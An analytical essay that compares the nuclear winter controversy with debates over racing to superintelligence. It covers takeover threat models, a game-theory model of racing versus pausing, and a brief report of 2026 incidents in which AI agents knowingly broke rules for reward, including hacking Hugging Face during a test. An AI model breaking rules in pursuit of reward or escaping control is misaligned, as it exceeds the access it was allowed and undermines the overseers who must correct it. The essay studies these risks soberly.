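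Thompson and Schneider wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the first studies now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They compared the new result to autumn, and "nuclear autumn" became a popular label for it. They also found that the harm grew gradually with the amount of smoke, with no sharp threshold. But they did not call the remaining effects harmless. A drop of 10 degrees in July would destroy most of a grain harvest.

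Scouras and colleagues describe later Cold War models, from the early 1990s, that ran for longer and let the ocean respond to the cold. These predicted that temperatures over land would fall by an average of 10 to 20°C, the monsoons would collapse, and the seas would still be as much as 5°C colder 20 months after the war.

### Russell Seitz's attack

Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, treated the 1986 revision as exposing a scandal. In "In from the Cold", published in *The National Interest* that autumn, he described the Earth of the TTAPS model as "a featureless, bone-dry billiard ball" where a weak sun shone 24 hours a day. He argued that the freezing result required a long series of pessimistic guesses to all be right, like a run of coins all landing heads. He also pointed to the Siberian forest fires of 1915, which covered a vast area with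 smoke but did not cause a great freeze.

The description of the model was fair, although the TTAPS group had stated those simplifications openly. The coin-tossing argument is weaker, because the National Research Council had made its own estimate of the smoke that was within about a fifth of the TTAPS total. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the original figure had come from a long run of lucky guesses. The Siberian comparison doesn't help much either, because smoke from smouldering forests is browner than smoke from cities and tends to stay lower.

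Seitz had a stronger case about the promotion. The publicity campaign before publication cost $100,000, according to Reason. Seitz believed that scientists had gone easy on the work because they liked its conclusion, and he quoted the physicist Victor Weisskopf as saying that the science was terrible but the psychology was perhaps good. These points bear on how far outsiders should have trusted scientists' public silence as a sign of agreement, though not on how cold a nuclear winter would get.

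One version of the concern has lasted. Scouras and colleagues, all physicists, found the papers hard to assess because key assumptions about fuel or smoke height were sometimes buried in earlier studies. They worry that journals can find competent reviewers only among the few people who already work on nuclear winter.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, as war began over Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, scientists debated what would happen if Iraqi forces set fire to the oil wells. On the television programme *Nightline* on 22 January, Sagan warned that sunlight could heat the smoke and lift it into the upper atmosphere, and that harvests in South Asia might fail as they had in Europe after the eruption of Tambora. Crutzen calculated that smoke might cover half the Northern Hemisphere within 100 days and cool the land beneath it by 5 to 10°C. The atmospheric physicist Fred Singer, who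 appeared with Sagan, expected the smoke to rise about a kilometre and rain out within days.

Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and crews took until November to put out the last fires. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew research aircraft through the smoke that spring, reported in *Science* in 1992 that it had stayed below about six kilometres. It had risen higher than Singer predicted but had not reached the stratosphere. Sagan admitted the mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*. He wrote that the sky over the Persian Gulf had been pitch black at noon and temperatures had dropped by 4 to 6°C, but that little smoke had risen high enough and Asia was spared.

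The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, and eight months at that rate would have produced less than a million tonnes. Each well also burned separately, without the heat of a whole city on fire. But the fires did test the assumption behind Sagan's forecast. He expected sunlight to lift black smoke even if it started low down, and in Kuwait it did not.

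Later evidence suggests the starting height matters. In 2017 a forest fire in British Columbia pushed smoke to about 12 kilometres, above most of the weather. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that sunlight then lifted it to 23 kilometres within two months. The lifting that Sagan described is real, at least for smoke that is already too high for rain to wash out.

Sagan and Crutzen had made a forecast that anyone could check within the year, and it was wrong. Critics of the nuclear winter theory have cited the failed forecast ever since. By 1994 scientists had essentially stopped publishing major new work on the subject.

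### An India–Pakistan war

Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the TTAPS group and several colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would explode over cities, that each would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima, and that about five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by 1.25°C on average and lost a tenth of its rain and snow, and the cold lasted for years.

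The same group also repeated the old superpower calculation with 150 million tonnes of soot. Average global temperature fell by seven to eight degrees and precipitation by 45 percent. After ten years the world was still four degrees colder than before.

In 1983 the TTAPS group expected the climate to recover within a few years. The newer models showed a longer winter because they included much more of the upper atmosphere, where the heated soot could rise far above the rain and stay there. Faster computers could also simulate the climate for a decade or more.

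### Los Alamos against Livermore

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, used the same climate model as a study by Robock's group to simulate the same India–Pakistan war. But they also simulated a burning district and calculated how far its smoke would rise, rather than assuming that the soot began high up. In their simulation, most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and rained out. They found modest climate effects in the first few years and wrote that none of their simulations "produced a nuclear winter effect".

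Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong sort of fire. The team had based its fuel load on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn per hectare than the centre of a crowded South Asian city, and no firestorm formed in its simulation. The dispute therefore depends on how much fuel such cities contain and whether a bomb would start a firestorm there.

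In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, the other weapons laboratory, took up the disagreement. They also simulated the fires, but they varied the amount of fuel. With dense fuel, the smoke rose high and the climate cooled much more than Los Alamos had found. The effects lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen years in other models.

| Study | What it changed | Cooling |
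|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | The starting point: even smoke, no winds or ocean | About 35°C, all-land planet |
| National Research Council, 1985 | Less smoke, half of it quickly rained out | About 10–25°C, continental interiors in summer |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Winds, warm oceans, more rainout | About 10–15°C, northern land in July |
| Robock's group, 2007, superpower war | Higher lofting, longer simulation | 7–8°C, global average |
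| Robock's group, 2007, India–Pakistan | A much smaller war | 1.25°C, global average |
| Los Alamos, 2018, India–Pakistan | Less fuel, no firestorm, low smoke | Slight |
| Livermore, 2020, India–Pakistan | Range of fuel densities | Larger than Los Alamos where fuel is dense |

The figures for land and for the whole globe are not directly comparable, because a global average includes the sea, which cools less. The middle of a continent gets much colder than that average suggests.

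Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article in Arms Control Today, argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, play it down. He also criticises the laboratories for not collaborating with university scientists who have studied the subject for decades. The pattern is real but has exceptions. Livermore's 2020 result moved away from Los Alamos's, and in 1984 Livermore researchers "qualitatively confirmed" the TTAPS conclusions in a report that Malhotra and Jaworek quote. A researcher's interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their fuel figures, but it can't show that the figures are wrong.

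### Two billion and five billion deaths

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people the remaining food could keep alive after the cooling caused by six different amounts of soot. With 5 million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. That number rose to about 2.1 billion with 37 million tonnes, and to about 5.3 billion with 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia.

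Malhotra and Jaworek describe these as people who could be "affected", but the paper's estimate is of people who could die. Its figure of more than two billion deaths from an India–Pakistan war is based on the use of at least 250 warheads of 100 kilotons, each with more than six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The paper also assumed that countries would stop trading food. That seems plausible in a panic, but governments might ration food, slaughter livestock early and give the feed to people, or plant hardier crops, and some of these measures would lower the death toll. The paper tested a few of them and found that they helped much less in the largest war. The bigger limitation is that the paper took the amount of soot as an input. If Los Alamos is right about how little soot would reach the stratosphere, the famine figures for a small war do not apply.

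### The National Academies and the UN panel

Congress asked for a new assessment in 2021, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee described four wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own. It criticised earlier studies for using tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has, and for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal when about half was more likely. Even so, the number of warheads in its largest war matches the top of the range Sagan gave for his threshold.

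According to Ross's summary of the literature the committee reviewed, studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagree about whether that much would get there. The committee mostly avoided saying which studies it found more credible. It listed what is poorly understood, including what modern cities are made of, how rubble burns, and how much soot rain would remove. It concluded that these uncertainties compound from one step to the next and prevent precise estimates of the outcome of any given war. The committee recommended that American agencies support projects to compare the models, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from their inputs.

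The United Nations is now doing its own study, its first on the subject since 1988. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024. France, Russia and Britain voted against it, although all three had signed the 2022 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), several Nordic governments abstained on UN resolutions of this kind, reportedly because they feared that others would use the resolutions against NATO's deterrence policy.

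The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes a group of 21 experts, chaired by the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, who are studying climate, farming, health, the economy and also fallout, which the National Academies left out. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos as a member, so the panel includes a scientist from one of the laboratories that Ross accuses of keeping apart. The panel held consultations in December 2025 and April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for September 2026. It has published no findings, and its report is due in 2027.

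In a statement from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament chief said the panel's purpose was to do more than repeat Reagan's phrase that a nuclear war cannot be won: "We must explain why it cannot be won".

### Did the policy argument need the extreme version?

The prediction of months of frost even after a summer war was too strong, at least for the northern continents as a whole. The claim that a small attack on cities could change the climate has some support from later research, which found serious effects from less than two megatons. Those effects are much milder than those of a superpower war. Extinction looks less likely than Sagan feared, since even Xia's worst case leaves roughly a billion people with enough to eat.

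The shared-catastrophe argument requires much less than this. In a full-scale war between two countries with thousands of warheads, retaliation would ruin the winner whatever happened to the climate. Climate matters most after a successful first strike, and even then, temperatures would only have to fall by several degrees to ruin the attacker's wheat and corn. Robock and Toon call this "self-assured destruction".

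The weak point was still that a strike on isolated silos might burn too little to cause a nuclear winter. The 1980s dispute did not settle this, because most critics were arguing about a general war.

Sagan's proposal to cut the arsenals below a threshold depended on there being one, and Thompson and Schneider found no such threshold. If the harm rises steadily with the smoke, every cut reduces the danger a little, but no particular number of warheads is safe. His argument about future generations also depended on human extinction. A famine that killed five billion people would be the worst event in history, but by his arithmetic it would count for very little compared with extinction.

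A more cautious case in 1983 would have been harder to refute. If Sagan had said that a large war would probably ruin at least one year's harvest in the attacker's own country, the 1986 results would have supported him. Because he had emphasized months of darkness and freezing temperatures, a revision that still implied mass starvation looked like a retreat.

### Why governments lost interest

Scouras and colleagues offer four explanations for why government interest faded: the Cold War ended, nobody agreed on what to do about the finding, the science stayed uncertain, and politics had been mixed up with it from the start. They give the first the most weight.

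That explanation fits the gap in research between 1994 and 2006 but not the first decline. By their own count, publications peaked soon after the TTAPS paper and had dropped to one or two a year by 1987, when the Soviet Union still existed and the two arsenals were near their largest. As they acknowledge, it also can't explain the past decade, which has seen war in Ukraine, a rapid Chinese buildup and a nuclear-armed North Korea.

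The lack of an acceptable remedy probably did more than the scientific dispute to keep officials from accepting nuclear winter. The only sure protection was to eliminate most nuclear weapons everywhere, which officials thought impossible or dangerous. Avoiding cities was a smaller step, but the Pentagon said its targeting was already restrained enough. Officials who accepted the finding would have faced a large problem with no remedy they were willing to adopt, so it was easier to doubt the science, which was uncertain enough to allow it.

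Scouras and colleagues found that people's views on nuclear winter closely follow their views on nuclear weapons. The researchers blame both the scientists who ended technical papers with calls for disarmament and the officials who used uncertainty as an excuse.

The sources of funding also changed. Government agencies provided most of the money in the 1980s. Later studies relied heavily on groups such as Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American foundation, although the weapons laboratories paid for their own. Participants at a Stockholm workshop that Pugwash helped organise in June 2026 thought the research was still badly underfunded, and noted that climate change and AI now compete for the attention people give to existential risks.

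### Paul Ingram's survey experiment

Most of the public has also forgotten about nuclear winter. Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 3,000 people online in January 2023, half in the United States and half in Britain. Only 7.5 percent of the Americans and 3.2 percent of the British said they had heard of nuclear winter from recent media or culture.

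Ingram then ran an experiment in which half the people in each country saw graphics about nuclear winter, based on the famine estimates by Xia and colleagues. Everyone read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether the West should retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support for retaliation was 16 percent lower among Americans who had seen the graphics and 13 percent lower among Britons who had seen them.

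Those are relative falls. Only about one person in five supported retaliation to begin with, so support fell by around three percentage points in each country. With about 750 people in each group, chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap that size. Support fell in both countries, which makes a real effect more likely, but the effect was small. The relative fall was larger, about a third, among supporters of the Democrats and of Labour.

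The experiment measured people's answers minutes after they saw the graphics, so it can't show whether the effect would last a week or survive a rebuttal from someone who cited Los Alamos. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to find.

It is even weaker evidence about officials. A president's advisers would know the arguments on both sides, and in a crisis they would be thinking about allies they had promised to defend and what the enemy would do if the United States did not respond. Weinberger and his staff read far more about nuclear winter than Ingram's respondents did, and kept their policy. A closer test would be a war game with serving or former officials in which only some teams received a briefing on the climate effects.

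## The claim that a race to superintelligence is a "suicide race"

In March 2023 Max Tegmark discussed nuclear famine and AI in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. They recorded it a few hours before the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and leads, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Summary*, a set of notes that a listener posted online, Tegmark said that rapidly building AI systems that are not fully safe "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". He also said that famine after a global nuclear war would kill 98 or 99 percent of people in northern countries. The episode's page links to the 2022 famine study by Xia and colleagues.

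Tegmark thought countries could slow down if public pressure made them all realise that an out-of-control AI would be bad for everyone. Sagan had hoped the prospect of nuclear winter would have much the same effect.

A month later Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared the public's reaction to superintelligence with a film in which people ignore an approaching asteroid. He mocked responses such as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". He thought superintelligence could bring enormous benefits if its goals matched human ones, but said researchers had no trustworthy plan for achieving that and needed more time. The word "suicide" therefore applies to the race, because racing uses up that time. He also accepted part of the adversary argument, writing that "No player can pause alone."

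### The "Manhattan Project" proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies and give their supplies top national priority.

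Tegmark (2024) replied on 20 November, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, that this would be a suicide race. He argued that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He said that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system, and that a race would leave no opportunity to find one. He called the contest a "hopium war", driven by a false hope of control. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, which would strengthen fields such as industry, medicine and defence while staying under human control.

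Parts of Tegmark's argument are weaker than he made them sound. A system that is better at AI research would not necessarily improve at a terrifying speed, because experiments also need chips, electricity and time. He also wrote that the leading experts agree there is no way to control such a system. That may be true of present methods, but Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided on how hard control will be. As evidence, Tegmark cited a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign that while thinking extinction unlikely, and all three companies kept building AI systems afterward.

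### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the claim. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under conditions like those at the time, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (quoted in Financial Advisor's *The Aliens Have Landed and We Created Them*). He and Soares set out the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

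Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody knows what most of the numbers do, and the system's goals may match the training only loosely. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants came to like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. In their view, a superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would have little reason to leave people the resources they need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with a system this powerful would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They therefore want an international treaty to stop the work, which states would enforce by destroying data centres if necessary.

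If they are right, the winner's nationality, caution and lead make no difference. The argument is simple, but it holds only if every method of control fails. Rendall and colleagues, however, write that none of these outcomes is certain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

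The case against racing does not require near-certainty of disaster, and claiming near-certainty could backfire, as Sagan's emphasis on the most extreme nuclear winter did. Someone who has heard that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone may take a 10 percent estimate less seriously as a result.

### Katzke and Futerman's argument

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept the assumptions of people who want to race and work out what follows from them:

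1. A state has a military reason to race only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and if governments understand this.
2. To give that advantage, the system would have to overcome rival armies, their nuclear deterrents and every other advanced AI, so losing control of it would do the greatest possible damage.
3. The advantage would also have to come suddenly, before rivals could respond.
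4. A sudden leap makes loss of control more likely, because methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a far more capable one.
5. Racing adds to the danger because each side moves people and computing power from control research to making its systems more capable.

The more powerful superintelligence would be, the stronger the military reason to race for it and the more dangerous the race. Anyone who argues that it would let the United States dominate China must also accept that losing control of it would be worse than an ordinary industrial accident.

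The argument won't persuade people who reject its first step. A government might want better AI for economic growth or for ordinary weapons, and Katzke and Futerman agree that seeking a general technological lead over China is different from racing to superintelligence. If AI spread slowly through the economy, as earlier industrial technologies did, the country that invented it first might not gain a decisive advantage.

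The fourth and fifth steps also show only that the risk is higher than it would otherwise be. If it started at one in a million, even a hundredfold increase would leave it at one in ten thousand. Katzke and Futerman overlook this when they write in their summary that the assumption behind racing implies a "high" probability of losing control. Their main conclusion requires only a more than negligible risk, though how much risk would make a state hold back depends on what it expects its rival to do.

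### Being overtaken, provoking war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without adopting the racers' assumptions. They identify three dangers in a race.

One risk of racing is that China overtakes the United States, and at most one side can win. If Washington announced a race, it could push China into one, and spies might wipe out an American lead. But the fear of coming second is usually a reason to go faster. It counts against racing only if China would go more slowly when the United States held back.

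The race could also lead to war. As AI speeds up combat, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could believe it would win. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

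In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes war more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because companies are already cutting corners on safety to keep up with one another. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy.

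Those who call the race a "suicide race" consider loss of control the new danger. The winner of a nuclear war could not escape nuclear winter either, but a superintelligent AI might resist attempts to deal with it, which smoke does not do. Developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety, and the temptation to ignore it grows the more a country values finishing first. Racing would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

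The risk also depends on the number of developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each built a superintelligence and each had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 40 percent.

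### Fearon's doubts about superintelligence

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asks in the collection by Kreps and colleagues how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. He compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He writes that if a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no defence against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research by force. Racing would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

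Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

The reply is correct, but Fearon never said that loss of control was improbable. He lists AI systems acting on their own as one of five possible security problems and says he has no considered view on it. He objects that if people can give an imaginary system any power they like, no evidence could count against the danger, and officials have nothing definite to plan for. Rendall and colleagues are open to this criticism when they suggest that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

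Fearon makes a stronger argument against a decisive advantage, concluding that getting AGI first would not let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. To disarm the rival, the attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile missiles and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Some of its plans would be impossible to predict, for example if a general chose between them by flipping a coin.

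If he is right, the main military reason for racing disappears, and so does the first step of Katzke and Futerman's argument. The danger of losing control may remain, because nuclear retaliation deters a government that has cities to lose but is much less useful against a program with copies on computers around the world. Such a program might not need to defeat an army either. Fearon worries that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and an uncontrolled system might use the same knowledge.

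Another sceptical paper, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the fear partly to films made after 1945, such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which taught audiences to expect disaster from uncontrolled science. That may explain why the warnings spread so easily, but nuclear weapons were dangerous regardless of the films, and AI could be too.

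### Surveys and the incidents of 2026

In his 2023 essay, Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. The question in the 2022 survey he cited was about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as an example, and the median estimate was 5 percent.

Rendall and colleagues report that in a larger survey in 2023, 40 percent of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. As a group, the respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many experts now expect AGI much sooner.

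These answers show that serious concern is common among people who study AI, not a fringe belief. They are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Knowing how to build a system does not make someone good at predicting what its successors will do decades later, and there are no past cases to check the forecasts against. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part in the survey. An AI could also seek power and fail to get it. And the survey had no question about how the risk would change if two countries were racing, which is what Tegmark's claim is about.

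Rendall and colleagues cite security incident reports published in 2026 by OpenAI, the research group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test.

The incidents support part of the control premise by showing that capable systems can act in ways their developers did not intend, and that the barriers around them can fail even at a leading company. A few years earlier, a critic could have called both ideas speculation. But these failures of control were temporary, because people discovered what had happened and could still restrict the systems afterwards. The reports also give no evidence that the systems wanted power for its own sake, or that competition between governments caused the failures.

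Like the Kuwait oil fires, the incidents of 2026 tested only part of a larger theory, but this time the result supported the warning. Their implications for superintelligence are less clear, because developers may learn from these failures and build better barriers, or more capable systems may become better at hiding what they do.

### Careful leaders and long leads

Many people who want the United States to race accept that superintelligence could be dangerous. They argue that a careful country should build it before a careless one does. If somebody is certain to build it, and a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of losing control while a careless one has a 20 percent chance, the careful one should go first.

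But caution can weaken under pressure. Tegmark wrote that AI company leaders had the best intentions but that the race made it hard for them to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure. Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States would be the careful country, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

Coming first would not remove the danger from the careless developer either, because that developer could still finish second and lose control of its own system. To prevent that, the winner would have to persuade its rival to stop, help it build safely or force it to give up. Using force would require the decisive advantage that Fearon doubts, and might mean war.

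Aschenbrenner's proposal to spend part of a lead on safety has a similar problem. If the United States were six months ahead but needed two years to learn how to control the system, it would have to either let China pass it or continue without knowing how to control it. Nobody knows how long the safety work would take, and the leader might not know how close its rival was.

Katzke and Futerman add that a long lead would be hard to keep. The Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union, and spies might steal the files that make up a trained AI model. Even if the secrets were safe, a rival that expected to lose might attack. It would have less reason to if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the sides that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military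 conflict. The players were not heads of state facing a real nuclear power, so the game is only weak evidence about what governments would do.

A lead is still worth having once a race has begun, because it could allow a few months of extra testing, which might prevent a disaster. A lead would help most if AI improved slowly, since the leader could then study each system before building the next. But the leader is also least likely to gain a decisive advantage when AI improves slowly.

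A careful country could also make the outcome safer without finishing first. Rendall and colleagues expect that if one state found a way to align AI and shared it, others would probably adopt it.

### Defeat by a hostile state

Some supporters of a race fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Aschenbrenner raised this possibility, and Rendall and colleagues consider it reasonable because of the power superintelligence would give a government to coerce and manipulate people.

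This seriously challenges the premise that the catastrophe is worse than losing to the rival. When Compton preferred slavery under the Nazis to the end of mankind, he could hope that Nazi rule would not last for ever. Sagan's argument about future generations is also less decisive here, because although extinction would prevent hundreds of trillions of people from being born, a permanent tyranny could make all of their lives miserable. Someone who cares about those people might reasonably think the two outcomes are closer in badness than Sagan's arithmetic suggests.

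Winning the race might not prevent tyranny, though. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Those people, who might lead a company or project or belong to the security establishment, would have a much better chance of carrying out a coup. In a race, they would also have built the system quickly and in secret, with little oversight from voters or courts.

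Fearon's work suggests that losing the race might be less disastrous than the racers fear. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If the United States kept a nuclear force that could survive an attack, China could not easily conquer it, even with much better AI. But a nuclear force would help less against propaganda or political manipulation, and Fearon expects AI to make both worse.

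### Is China racing?

The commission proposed a race because it assumed China was competing for AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to beat China. Neither country has kept its AI work as secret as the nuclear powers kept their weapons programmes. The United States has even loosened its export controls to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

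The first Manhattan Project is a warning about such assumptions. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in the war, American investigators found that the German project had made little progress, but the American one continued.

If China is not racing, the case for the commission's proposal is much weaker. The danger Tegmark described would remain, because an American system could escape control even without a foreign competitor. An American programme might also start a race, since Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to respond.

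Tegmark was referring to a race between companies as well as countries, and Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting comes from commercial competition. Rival companies can push each other to neglect safety even if their governments are not competing. But a government can impose the same safety rules on every company in its territory, while no authority can impose them on both the United States and China. If the race is mainly between American companies, the US government could slow much of it without an agreement with China.

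## When fear of a common loss makes restraint rational

A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence has to decide how much of its chance of winning the race it would give up to reduce that risk. Roussel and colleagues quantified this tradeoff in a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That affiliation is a reason to check the arithmetic, and the appendix gives the formulas needed to do so.

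### How the model works

Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state can win safely, see its rival win safely, or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival because the winner lost control. Five quantities determine what it should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
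- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is measured against the value of a safe win. With W at 1, a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below losing as losing is below winning.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overcome a head start. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.
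- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

Racing is faster than pausing but more dangerous. If its rival pauses, a state that races multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ), which is about 4.5 when s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1. That would raise an even chance of winning to 82 percent.

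### Equal rivals

With equal rivals, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give state A these prospects:

| | A's chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| A races, B pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| A pauses, B races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose B pauses. If A pauses too, it gives up 19.5 percentage points of its chance of winning and removes a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing is therefore better for A if C is above about 1.6 (19.5 divided by 12.3).

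If B races, A loses 24.3 points by pausing and reduces the danger by only 2.7, because B will probably win and take the same risk. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

Below 1.6, each state races no matter what the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does, which they call Trust. Katzke and Futerman see this trust dilemma in the race to superintelligence. Above 8.9, both pause without needing assurance, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony.

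The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a head start. The next table gives the value of C above which each state should pause, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Leader, if follower pauses | Leader, if follower races | Follower, if leader pauses | Follower, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

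A leader has less reason to cut corners because it will probably win without doing so. With a gap of 0.2, it would still have a 62 percent chance of winning if it paused and the follower raced. The follower would have only a 12 percent chance if both paused. So if C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome called Subversion.

The thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more. For equal rivals, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ while leaving W at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

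### What a campaigner would have to prove

A fear strong enough to support an agreement may be far too weak to support stopping alone. An official who puts C at 5 should welcome a joint pause between equals and keep to it, but should race if the rival will race. So a government may be quite frightened and still race. People who want it to stop alone would have to persuade it that catastrophe is more than five times as bad as it needs to be to justify a joint pause.

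When one state is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade. With a gap of 0.1, the leader would keep an agreement if C were above 0.4, but the follower would keep it only if C were above 2.8. A campaign that convinced only the leading state would therefore not be enough.

### A pause that still has a winner

A joint pause in this model is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a ban. One state still builds superintelligence, and when W is 1 the other gets nothing. A state that pauses alone also stays in the race, with an 18 percent chance of beating an equal rival.

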